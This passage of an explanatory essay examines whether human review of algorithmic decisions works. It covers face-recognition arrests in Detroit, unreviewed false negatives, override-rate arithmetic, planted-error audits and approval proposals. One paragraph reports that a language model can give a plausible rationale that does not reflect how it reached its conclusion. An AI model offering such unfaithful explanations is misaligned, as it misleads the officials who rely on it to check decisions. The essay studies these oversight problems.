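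Elsewhere, the people with doubts had no power to act on them. In 2020 Ofqual, England's exams regulator, used an algorithm to standardise the grades of students who couldn't sit exams during the pandemic. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. According to the EDPS, Ofqual had an external advisory group that could not change how Ofqual applied the algorithm. The Royal Statistical Society offered to help review the algorithm, and Ofqual asked it to sign a non-disclosure agreement.

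### A second check that repeats the first

Police often say that a face-recognition match is only a lead, which an officer must confirm before making an arrest. The arrest of Robert Williams in Detroit shows how this check can fail.

In October 2018 someone stole watches worth about $3,800 from a shop. Michigan's state police ran a still from the security video through face-recognition software, which returned an old driving-licence photograph of Williams. The report carried a warning to detectives that the match was an investigative lead and did not justify an arrest. A detective put the photograph in a line-up with five others and showed it to a security contractor, who had watched the video but not witnessed the theft. The contractor picked Williams. In January 2020 police arrested him at home, in front of his family, and held him for about 30 hours.

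At the line-up, the contractor compared the same video with the same photograph that the software had already compared, so the result was not the separate confirmation it appeared to be. The software had searched a large database for a face like the thief's. If the thief isn't in the database, such a search still tends to return an innocent person who looks similar, and a human will find the match convincing because of the same resemblance.

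Some invented figures show how much this matters. Assume that half of all matches are correct, and that a witness picks the right person from a line-up 60% of the time. If the witness picks an innocent suspect only 5% of the time, a positive identification raises the probability that the match is correct from 50% to 92%:

0.6 / (0.6 + 0.05) = 0.92

If the innocent suspect is a close lookalike whom the witness picks 40% of the time, the probability rises only to 60%:

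0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4) = 0.60

The form in the police file would be the same in both cases.

A witness who was at the scene can also confirm a mistaken face-recognition match. In 2023 Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a robbery and carjacking. The victim had picked her photograph from a line-up that police compiled after a face-recognition search. Evidence of a different kind, such as phone records or an alibi, would not repeat the software's mistake. Under a 2024 settlement with Williams, Detroit police may no longer arrest someone based solely on a face-recognition match or a line-up that directly follows one.

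### The people nobody looks at

In many programmes, staff review only the people the system selects. This can correct false positives but not false negatives, because nobody opens the files of people the system wrongly passed over.

Consider a system that screens 10,000 reports of possible harm to children, 200 of which concern a child in real danger.

| | Child in danger | Child not in danger |
|---|---|---|
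| Flagged and reviewed | 140 | 860 |
| Not flagged and not reviewed | 60 | 8,940 |

Perfect reviewers would clear all 860 false positives and act on the 140 real cases. The office's records would show no failed checks, but 60 children, or 30% of those in danger, would get no help. More reviewers or more time per file would not reduce that number if reviewers saw only the flagged reports.

How much this matters depends on what the flag leads to. If a fraud model misses a false claim, the public loses some money, but when a system allocates protection or help, a person it misses goes without it and may not know that they were assessed. Spain's police are less exposed to this problem because an officer meets every woman who reports violence and can raise a low score. However, officers accept the score 95% of the time, so meeting every woman is not enough to ensure that low scores are corrected.

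One-sided review also distorts what an office learns, even if reviewers decide every file correctly. Suppose two groups each have 5,000 claimants, of whom 100 have made a false claim. If the office checks 1,000 randomly chosen people in one group and 200 in the other, it will find about 20 false claims in the first and four in the second. A manager who counts confirmed cases will see five times as much fraud in the first group, though the rates are identical. A model trained on the same records, with everyone unchecked counted as honest, will direct more checks to the first group.

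Appeals don't reveal many of the cases a model passes over, because people rarely appeal against not being investigated, and those who miss out on help often don't know why. DWP is unusual in sending its reviewers a random sample of low-risk requests, which gives the department some view of these cases.

### When software writes the case file

A similar problem can arise within a single file when general-purpose AI, such as the language models behind chatbots, summarises the evidence or drafts a decision. A reviewer who reads only the summary can't tell what the system left out.

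Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, argue that systems that write summaries or assessments undermine human oversight more deeply than risk scores do. They write about policing but expect the same failure in other public services. A risk-scoring system estimates a probability, and the official decides whether it makes sense in light of other facts. A system that writes a summary or assessment does the analysis that the official would otherwise have done. To find a mistake in it, the official must either already know the correct analysis, in which case the summary was unnecessary, or work it out, which repeats the work the summary was supposed to save. Relins and Birks therefore consider it incoherent to promise both the full saving in time and meaningful human review.

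They add that such text is hard to question because it is fluent. A model can give a plausible reason for its conclusion that doesn't reflect how it reached that conclusion. It can also introduce bias through its choice of words, for example by calling one person "aggressive" and another "distressed" for the same behaviour. A reviewer who sees one report at a time has no other report to compare the wording with.

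Many rules demand closer scrutiny only for "high-stakes" uses, and Relins and Birks think this distinction breaks down inside a large organisation. An officer might use AI to summarise an incident report as a minor administrative convenience. A supervisor might later rely on the summary to decide whether a child or vulnerable adult needs protection, a use that nobody considered when approving the tool. The omission of one sentence could then matter a great deal.

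Relins and Birks recommend that police forces prefer narrow tools where these can do the job, and pause operational use of general-purpose models until there are methods and evidence to evaluate them for specific police tasks. They argue that a narrow tool has a known error rate and a record of how it tends to fail, whereas nobody has yet defined a correct summary for most police work, so a general-purpose model's failures at summarising can't be counted in the same way. This is their response to the objection that all AI is uncertain and that agencies have always managed this through procedures.

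The argument is persuasive about omissions but goes too far on other errors. Checking a statement is often much quicker than writing it. If each sentence of a summary refers to a page in the file, an official can confirm in a minute or two that a claimant reported losing a job in March. But the official would miss a doctor's letter on page 60 that the summary omits, because the only way to rule out omissions is to read the file.

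Bias in written summaries is also easier to measure than Relins and Birks suggest. In *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (2025), Rickman had several language models summarise versions of 617 older people's real care records that differed only in the person's gender. Google's Gemma model described men's health problems more often and more directly than women's, while Meta's Llama 3 showed no such difference. An agency could run this kind of test before choosing a model, though it would not help an individual social worker, who sees only one version.

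The value of an AI summary also depends on what the official would do without it. An official with four minutes for each case, like the Polish counsellors, won't read an 80-page file, so a decent summary may be better than a glance at the first page. Officials also leave things out of their own summaries. Relins and Birks would probably reply that this is a reason to measure both AI and human summaries. That is fair, but officials' limits weaken the case for treating the old procedure as safe in the meantime. A pause is easiest to justify where the summary would replace an official's reading of evidence about a person's liberty, safety or income.

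In *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025), the UK Home Office reports on a trial of a tool that summarised the transcripts of asylum interviews. The tool saved decision-makers an average of 23 minutes per case, but 9% of the summaries were inaccurate or lacked references to the transcript, and the Home Office removed them from the pilot. Even without those summaries, fewer than half of the users said the tool gave them the correct information.

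The time saved is hard to assess without knowing what the decision-makers no longer read. An asylum claim can depend on a small detail, such as a date that seems to conflict with an earlier statement, and a summary might omit the conflict or the applicant's explanation. The Home Office also tested a tool that finds and summarises official guidance on applicants' home countries. This tool saved more time, 37 minutes per case, and left decision-makers to read the applicant's own account in full.

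## How to test whether a human check works

The Home Office counted how many of its AI-written summaries were inaccurate. An agency can also count how many of a system's errors its officials catch and how many correct outputs they wrongly override, although none of the main rules on human oversight requires this. *Humanwashing* advises anyone who hears that a system has a "human in the loop" to ask what effect the human has and what evidence there is of that effect. Auditors can answer these questions by examining the conditions in which reviewers work and the decisions they make.

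### Four conditions

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, treat reducing risk as the main purpose of oversight and argue that a person must meet four conditions to do it effectively. The person needs the power to intervene in the system or its effects, and access to enough information to recognise a risk and know what would reduce it. The person also needs self-control, which means being able to choose an action and carry it out. Someone too tired to pay attention lacks it, and so, according to the EDPS, does an official who is afraid to override the system. Finally, the person needs fitting intentions. An official who overrides an admissions system whenever it ranks people of colour highly may meet the other three conditions but makes the outcome worse.

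An auditor could look for evidence like this in a benefits office:

| Condition | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Power to intervene | When an official reverses a test case in the live software, the payment is released | The old flag still blocks the payment |
| Access to information | Officials can open the whole file and explain what the score leaves out | Officials see only a score or a summary |
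| Agency | Officials catch as many errors at the end of a shift as at the start, and say in confidential interviews that they feel free to disagree | Quotas leave too little time to read, or colleagues have got into trouble for overriding |
| Fitting intentions | Targets reward correct decisions, and overrides don't favour one group without good reason | Officials have to meet a savings target |

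The conditions can affect one another. *Don't blame me* reports an experiment in which people felt they knew less about the situation when the AI left them without a meaningful choice.

This evidence can help explain why a check fails, but it doesn't prove that a check works. Sterz and colleagues require "sufficient" knowledge and deliberately leave the amount open, because it varies with the task. An auditor can test whether an official knows enough by seeing whether they catch errors. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. They also divide monitoring into steps that help an auditor trace a missed error. If an official confirms a false fraud flag, for example, the auditor can check whether the payslip that disproved it was in the file, whether the official noticed it, and whether they understood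 it.

### Why the override rate proves little

Agencies and their critics often quote the override rate, the share of cases in which reviewers depart from the system's output, because it is easy to calculate. Suppose a system makes 100,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 5% of them wrong. Reviewer A catches 30% of the errors but also overturns 3% of the correct decisions. Reviewer B catches 87% of the errors and overturns no correct decisions. Both have an override rate of 4.35%, but A increases the number of wrong decisions from 5,000 to 6,350, while B reduces it to 650.

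| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| System errors corrected, out of 5,000 | 1,500 | 4,350 |
| Correct decisions spoiled, out of 95,000 | 2,850 | 0 |
| Override rate | 4.35% | 4.35% |
| Errors after review | 6,350 | 650 |

The two reviewers have the same override rate, but A leaves more errors than the system made alone, while B removes most of the system's errors. A reviewer who overrode 4.35% of decisions at random would leave about 8,900 errors.

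As explained earlier, review helps only if it corrects more decisions than it spoils. With *c* as the share of errors caught and *d* as the share of correct decisions overturned, that means here:

0.05*c* > 0.95*d*, so *c* > 19*d*

A reviewer who overturns 3% of correct decisions must therefore catch more than 57% of the errors. The multiplier of 19 depends on how often the system is wrong. If a new version made errors in only 1% of decisions, the multiplier would rise to 99. Reviewers who had improved the old version's decisions might then make the new version's decisions worse. For the fraud flags in the first section's example, most of which were wrong, the multiplier is only about 0.33.

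An auditor can find out whether review reduces errors without knowing the system's error rate. Each correct override removes one error and each mistaken override adds one, so review reduces errors only if more than half of the overrides are correct. That share is 34% for A and 100% for B. The auditor can estimate it by establishing the right answer in a random sample of overrides. This sample doesn't show how many errors the reviewer accepted. The test also applies only to decisions with two possible outcomes, because an official who changes the amount of a payment, for example, may replace one wrong figure with another.

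A poor result could mean that a reviewer can't tell good outputs from bad ones or that they override too readily. Signal detection theory, a method for analysing how people pick out signals from noise, separates these explanations. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) recommends it because people with the same overall performance can make different kinds of error. In its standard form:

ability = *z*(*c*) − *z*(*d*)

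Here *z* converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve. Reviewer A's ability is −0.52 − (−1.88), or 1.36. A reviewer with the same ability who demanded stronger evidence, and overturned only 0.5% of correct decisions, would catch about 11% of the errors. They would correct about 557 decisions and wrongly overturn 475, leaving slightly fewer errors than if there were no review. Telling A to demand stronger evidence would therefore help, but catching many more errors without overturning more correct decisions would take better information, more time or more skill.

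### When some errors matter more

These totals count all errors equally, but wrongly stopping a benefit can make someone lose their home, while an unnecessary check may delay a payment by a day. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) uses a model in which the amount of evidence a person should require before acting depends on how harmful or beneficial each outcome would be. If the errors that Reviewer A corrects are on average five times as harmful as the ones A introduces, the multiplier falls from 19 to 3.8. A then needs to catch only 11.4% of the errors, and meets that threshold.

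The agency should set these weights before it sees the results, because almost any reviewer can look useful with suitable weights. The audit should also report wrongful refusals and wrongful payments separately, and for each group of claimants, so that people who prefer different weights can do their own calculation.

### Planted errors

The most direct way to measure a catch rate is to give reviewers cases that contain known errors. Airport security already does this with Threat Image Projection. As EDPS describes, the system inserts realistic but fictional threats into X-ray images at unpredictable times, then immediately tells the screener whether they found or missed them. A benefits office could add invented claims with wrong flags to the ordinary queue. With 50 such claims, Reviewer A would catch about 15 and Reviewer B about 43, a difference too large to be due to chance.

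The office also has to include cases that the system got right, because a reviewer who overrides everything will catch every planted error. *To Err Is Human* (2025) used a separate test for each kind of mistake when evaluating an AI tool that checks research papers. The researchers inserted 90 errors to see how many the tool found, and asked people to judge whether 316 problems it had reported were real. For a reviewer who catches 30% of errors, the break-even rate of wrongful overrides is about 1.6%. By the 3/*n* rule for random samples, the reviewer would have to review about 190 correct cases without wrongly overriding any to show that their rate is below 1.6%.

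Planted errors may be easier or harder to find than real ones. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, put 100 errors into ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI systems. The best caught 71 and the worst 30. Every system missed the same seven errors, all of them omissions Litvak had made by deleting information from a paper. A benefits office that planted only wrong figures could therefore overestimate how well its reviewers notice a missing doctor's letter. Litvak did not measure false alarms and does not know how closely the planted errors resemble real ones.

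The test also needs to reproduce the normal workload. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) had an AI model check short financial reports in which the researchers had planted wrong figures. When the model could look up one line of a company's accounts, it caught a third of the errors, and with nine lookups it caught them all. The experiment didn't test people, but it is a good reason to test officials at their usual pace. An official who gets an hour for a test file and four minutes for a real one will do much better in the test than in normal work. Planting many errors in one week would also inflate the results, because people become less vigilant when errors are rare.

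Testing takes time that officials could spend on real claimants. At ten minutes a file, 50 planted errors and 190 correct cases would take one reviewer 40 hours. An office could spread the cases across a team, but it would then learn the team's average performance and little about any one reviewer.

The office should never plant an error by changing a real person's score. It can use an invented claimant or a disguised copy of a closed case, make sure no letter or payment goes out, and keep the test cases out of the training data. Staff should know that tests take place, but not which files are tests. It would also be sensible to use the results to train staff before using them to judge individuals, because a reviewer afraid of missing a planted error may start overriding good decisions.

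### Second reviews and random samples

In a blind second review, another official decides a real case without seeing the system's output or the first official's decision. A senior colleague or panel then examines any disagreement. The EDPS distinguishes this parallel review from a sequential one, in which the second official knows what the first decided. A sequential review may be a useful final safeguard, but a parallel one is a better test because the second official can't copy the system's output or the first official's decision.

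Two officials who agree may both be wrong, particularly if the file lacks a document they both needed. In cases that call for judgement, there may not be a single right answer. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* gives the example of hiring software whose provider promises that the selection rate for women will be at least 80% of the rate for men. If the software picks three of ten women and four of ten men, the ratio is 75%, which breaks the promise, but picking one more woman would make the rates equal. A recruiter who accepts that shortlist has not clearly missed an error. Blind reviews of such cases measure how consistent officials are. Planted errors work best where the facts determine the right answer, such as when an income figure is wrong.

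An auditor should also investigate a random sample of the decisions that reviewers accepted. In a sample of 300, the auditor would expect about 11 errors from Reviewer A and two from Reviewer B. The sample must include cases the system never flagged, since reviewers who see only flagged cases can't catch errors in the rest. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) illustrates the benefit of checking unflagged cases with a simulation of the main American food-assistance programme. When staff corrected only 60% of the real errors that AI flagged, 17 jurisdictions met the target for payment errors using the flags alone. Adding ordinary review, which can also find errors in unflagged cases, raised the number to 24.

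EDPS points out that random sampling has an ethical drawback, because it usually finds mistakes after they have done harm, and it does not help people whose cases are not in the sample. The agency should at least correct the wrong decisions it finds and search for others with the same cause.

An agency can measure how far a score influences officials by showing it to them in a randomly chosen half of cases. Hiding the score in the other half is harder to justify once there is evidence that it helps, as there was in Grimon and Mills's child-protection trial. An agency with such evidence should not keep hiding scores just to collect more.

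### Time logs and appeals

Software can record how long an official had a file open and which documents they read. These logs cost little and can expose inadequate checks, such as an 80-page file that was open for only 20 seconds. A longer time doesn't prove that a check was good, since the file may have stayed open while the official was at lunch. Detailed logs are also a form of surveillance, and officials who know that managers monitor these times may leave files open longer without reading more. An agency can reduce both problems by looking at team totals and opening individual records only when there is a specific reason.

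Appeals can help to show why reviewers miss errors, but not how many they miss. If a claimant won with a document that was already in the file, the reviewer overlooked or misunderstood it. If the document was new, the office may need to contact claimants before it decides.

*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) suggests also recording near misses and how often staff refer problems to someone more senior, and checking afterwards whether reviewers could in practice have changed the outcome. A near miss might be a wrongful refusal that an official notices just before the letter goes out. If the same fault causes ten of these in a month, the agency should fix the system.

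### Checklists and experiments

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) contrasts experiments of this kind with checklists. An auditor can quickly confirm that a stop button exists and that staff attended a course on automation bias, but neither fact shows that anyone will press the button at the right time. Experiments provide that evidence, but they need people who know how to design and interpret them, and the results may not apply in another office. It is also unclear how often the experiments should be repeated.

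Langer and colleagues suggest using a checklist, and running experiments where it doesn't give a clear enough answer. This would suit low-risk systems. For a system that can stop someone's income, a checklist can find obvious faults, but even a perfect score should not replace an experiment. The agency could repeat the experiment after a major change to the model, the workload or the staff.

Langer and colleagues warn that without agreed standards, almost any arrangement could pass as compliant, and an organisation could always find a justification afterwards. The EDPS calls for standard measures of how well human oversight performs. A minimum set might be how often reviewers catch the system's errors, how often they wrongly override it, and how many errors remain after review, each with its margin of uncertainty.

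### Designing a better check

If a human check does badly in a test, one remedy is to have officials record their own decision before they see the system's output. A score seen first can act as an anchor. Sterz and colleagues explain that someone who sees a high risk score tends to notice the facts that support it. Deciding first counters this, and Green cites experiments in which it improved the results of people working with algorithms. It also gives an auditor better evidence, because the records show how often the score led officials to change a right answer to a wrong one, or a wrong answer to a right one.

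This takes longer and doesn't suit urgent decisions. Sterz and colleagues note that people are also less willing to accept a system that makes them think about a case first. It won't work fully if officials receive only flagged cases, because they will know from receiving a file that something looks suspicious. The office would need to mix in unflagged cases, as DWP does with its control group.

If officials must file a report only when they override the system, they may accept an output they think is wrong because they can't explain their doubts well. Removing the report would make overrides harder to audit. It is fairer to require a short reason for both acceptances and overrides, or for a random sample of all cases.

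Other measures concern the job itself. Sterz and colleagues recommend showing trainees examples of the system's mistakes, though Green points out that training can reduce automation bias but not eliminate it. Sterz and colleagues also warn against giving one person conflicting roles, such as requiring a manager both to hire the highest-rated candidates and to prevent unfair selection. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) links stimulating tasks to the ability to stay attentive, and suggests that motivating, satisfying work could make overseers more likely to have the right intentions.

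An agency can also reduce the number of cases people have to check. Sterz and colleagues describe conformal prediction, in which the system produces a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. If the set has only one answer, the system decides. Otherwise, a person chooses from the set. This has improved accuracy in some tasks. But in a benefits office, every case the system decides would be a solely automated decision, subject to the legal limits on such decisions. The chosen probability also allows some of those decisions to be wrong.

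### Green's proposal for prior approval

Green's survey found that governments rely on human oversight without evidence that it works. Green would require them to provide that evidence before they use an algorithm, and to explain in writing why an algorithm is appropriate at all. Green would forbid uses that violate rights however accurate the algorithm is, including police facial recognition. For other uses, the algorithm's role would depend on how much discretion the decision requires and how trustworthy the algorithm is. A reliable algorithm could play the main role in a decision governed by clear rules, but an unreliable one would have no role in a decision that depends on individual circumstances. In intermediate cases, people would mainly or solely make the decisions, and the algorithm would have a role only as far as rigorous research showed that it helped.

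If the plan relies on human oversight, the agency must show that people can provide it. Green suggests testing laypeople first, because experiments with them are quick and can reveal problems early. The next step would be to test practitioners in a laboratory. The agency would adopt the system only if the results suggested that it improved decisions and that people could oversee it. The agency would also need a plan to monitor the check after launch, for example by looking for racial disparities in overrides.

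The agency would then publish its report and wait for approval from the public or a democratically accountable body. Green's model for local government is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The ordinance requires city departments to report on the uses and effects of any surveillance technology, and the City Council discusses the report at an open meeting before approving or rejecting the plan. State and federal agencies could use notice and comment, the American procedure in which an agency publishes a proposed regulation, invites comments and responds to them in the final version.

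One advantage of testing is that it moves responsibility from the caseworker to the officials who chose the system. Those officials could no longer blame a caseworker for missing errors if they had never checked whether anyone could find them.

The laboratory stage is the weakest part of the proposal. Staff in Allegheny County caught faulty scores partly by using records and talking to colleagues, which a laboratory test might leave out. A test could also overstate reviewers' performance if participants had more time than they would at work. After the laboratory test, the agency could run a silent trial, in which the model scores real cases but nobody acts on the scores, and use those cases to test reviewers. The agency should test its existing procedure in the same way, because keeping human decisions as the default could preserve biases like those of Amsterdam's caseworkers.

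### Institutionalised distrust

Laux, who also helped develop the distinction between constitutive and corrective roles, is more concerned with the institutions around the reviewer. The idea of "institutionalised distrust" comes from democratic theory. Democracies hold elections and divide power because officials may be mistaken, biased or self-interested, and these safeguards give people a reason to trust the government. EDPS sets out Laux's six principles for applying this to human oversight:

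- **Justification:** an organisation explains in detail why it needs the system and what it expects from it.
- **Periodic mandates:** auditors and review panels serve limited terms or rotate, so that they don't become too close to the people they check.
- **Collective decisions:** several people or bodies share the work of supervision.
- **Limited competence:** each body has a narrow mandate, and none controls the whole process.
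- **Justiciability and accountability:** people can challenge the institutions in court.
- **Transparency:** the organisation discloses how oversight works, whether it relies on AI and how reviewers performed in tests.

Green's process focuses on the decision to adopt a system, while several of Laux's principles apply for as long as the system is in use. The two proposals are compatible, and both require evidence that the human check works.

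Some of the principles have drawbacks. An auditor who must leave after three years takes their knowledge of the system with them. Sharing supervision can also leave nobody clearly responsible, a risk that Gaube and colleagues identified when they applied their framework to a hiring process with two designated overseers. EDPS adds that distrust may not work if an organisation's own norms are biased, because every member of a panel may share those norms. Laux presents the principles as a structure for local arrangements and doesn't promise that they will remove all risk.

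### Delay, cost and who approves

*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) illustrates how slow notice and comment can be with a recent revision of the American air-quality standard for fine particles, which took three years, 700,000 comments and a 200-page introduction to change one number. Federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory, including 445 high-impact ones. If even the high-impact systems went through a similar process, many would be out of date before anyone approved them.

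An air-quality standard affects whole industries, so it is an extreme comparison for a tool that sorts benefit claims. A city council can also decide much faster. But delay can do harm even when nobody profits from the system. If a risk score helps protect children, the children whom staff assess before it is approved don't get that help.

Caputo instead proposes "deference to audit", in which courts would give more weight to an agency's decisions if the agency had audited its AI against set standards of quality, fairness and accuracy. One audit could support many decisions, and a separate rule would specify which changes to a model require a new legal process. This would be quicker and cheaper than public approval of every system, but it depends heavily on the quality of the audit. If the audit tested only the model, the court would learn nothing about the officials who use it.

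It also matters who approves a system. An elected council can be held to account, but its members may not understand the evidence, and strict fraud controls can be popular with voters who will never face them. The Dutch parliament, for example, passed the harsh childcare benefit law that hurt many parents. A specialist regulator would understand the tests better but have a weaker democratic mandate. According to Crick, the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights has recommended both a new regulator and prior approval for high-risk systems.

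People likely to be affected should also have a formal role, but a purely advisory one may not be enough. Amsterdam's Participation Council, which included benefit recipients, called for an end to Smart Check more than a year before the city tried it on real applications. As a compromise, a regulator could judge the technical evidence and an elected body could decide whether the purpose justifies the remaining errors, after a public hearing where claimants' representatives can respond. Approval could expire after two years unless the agency published new test results for the model and its reviewers.
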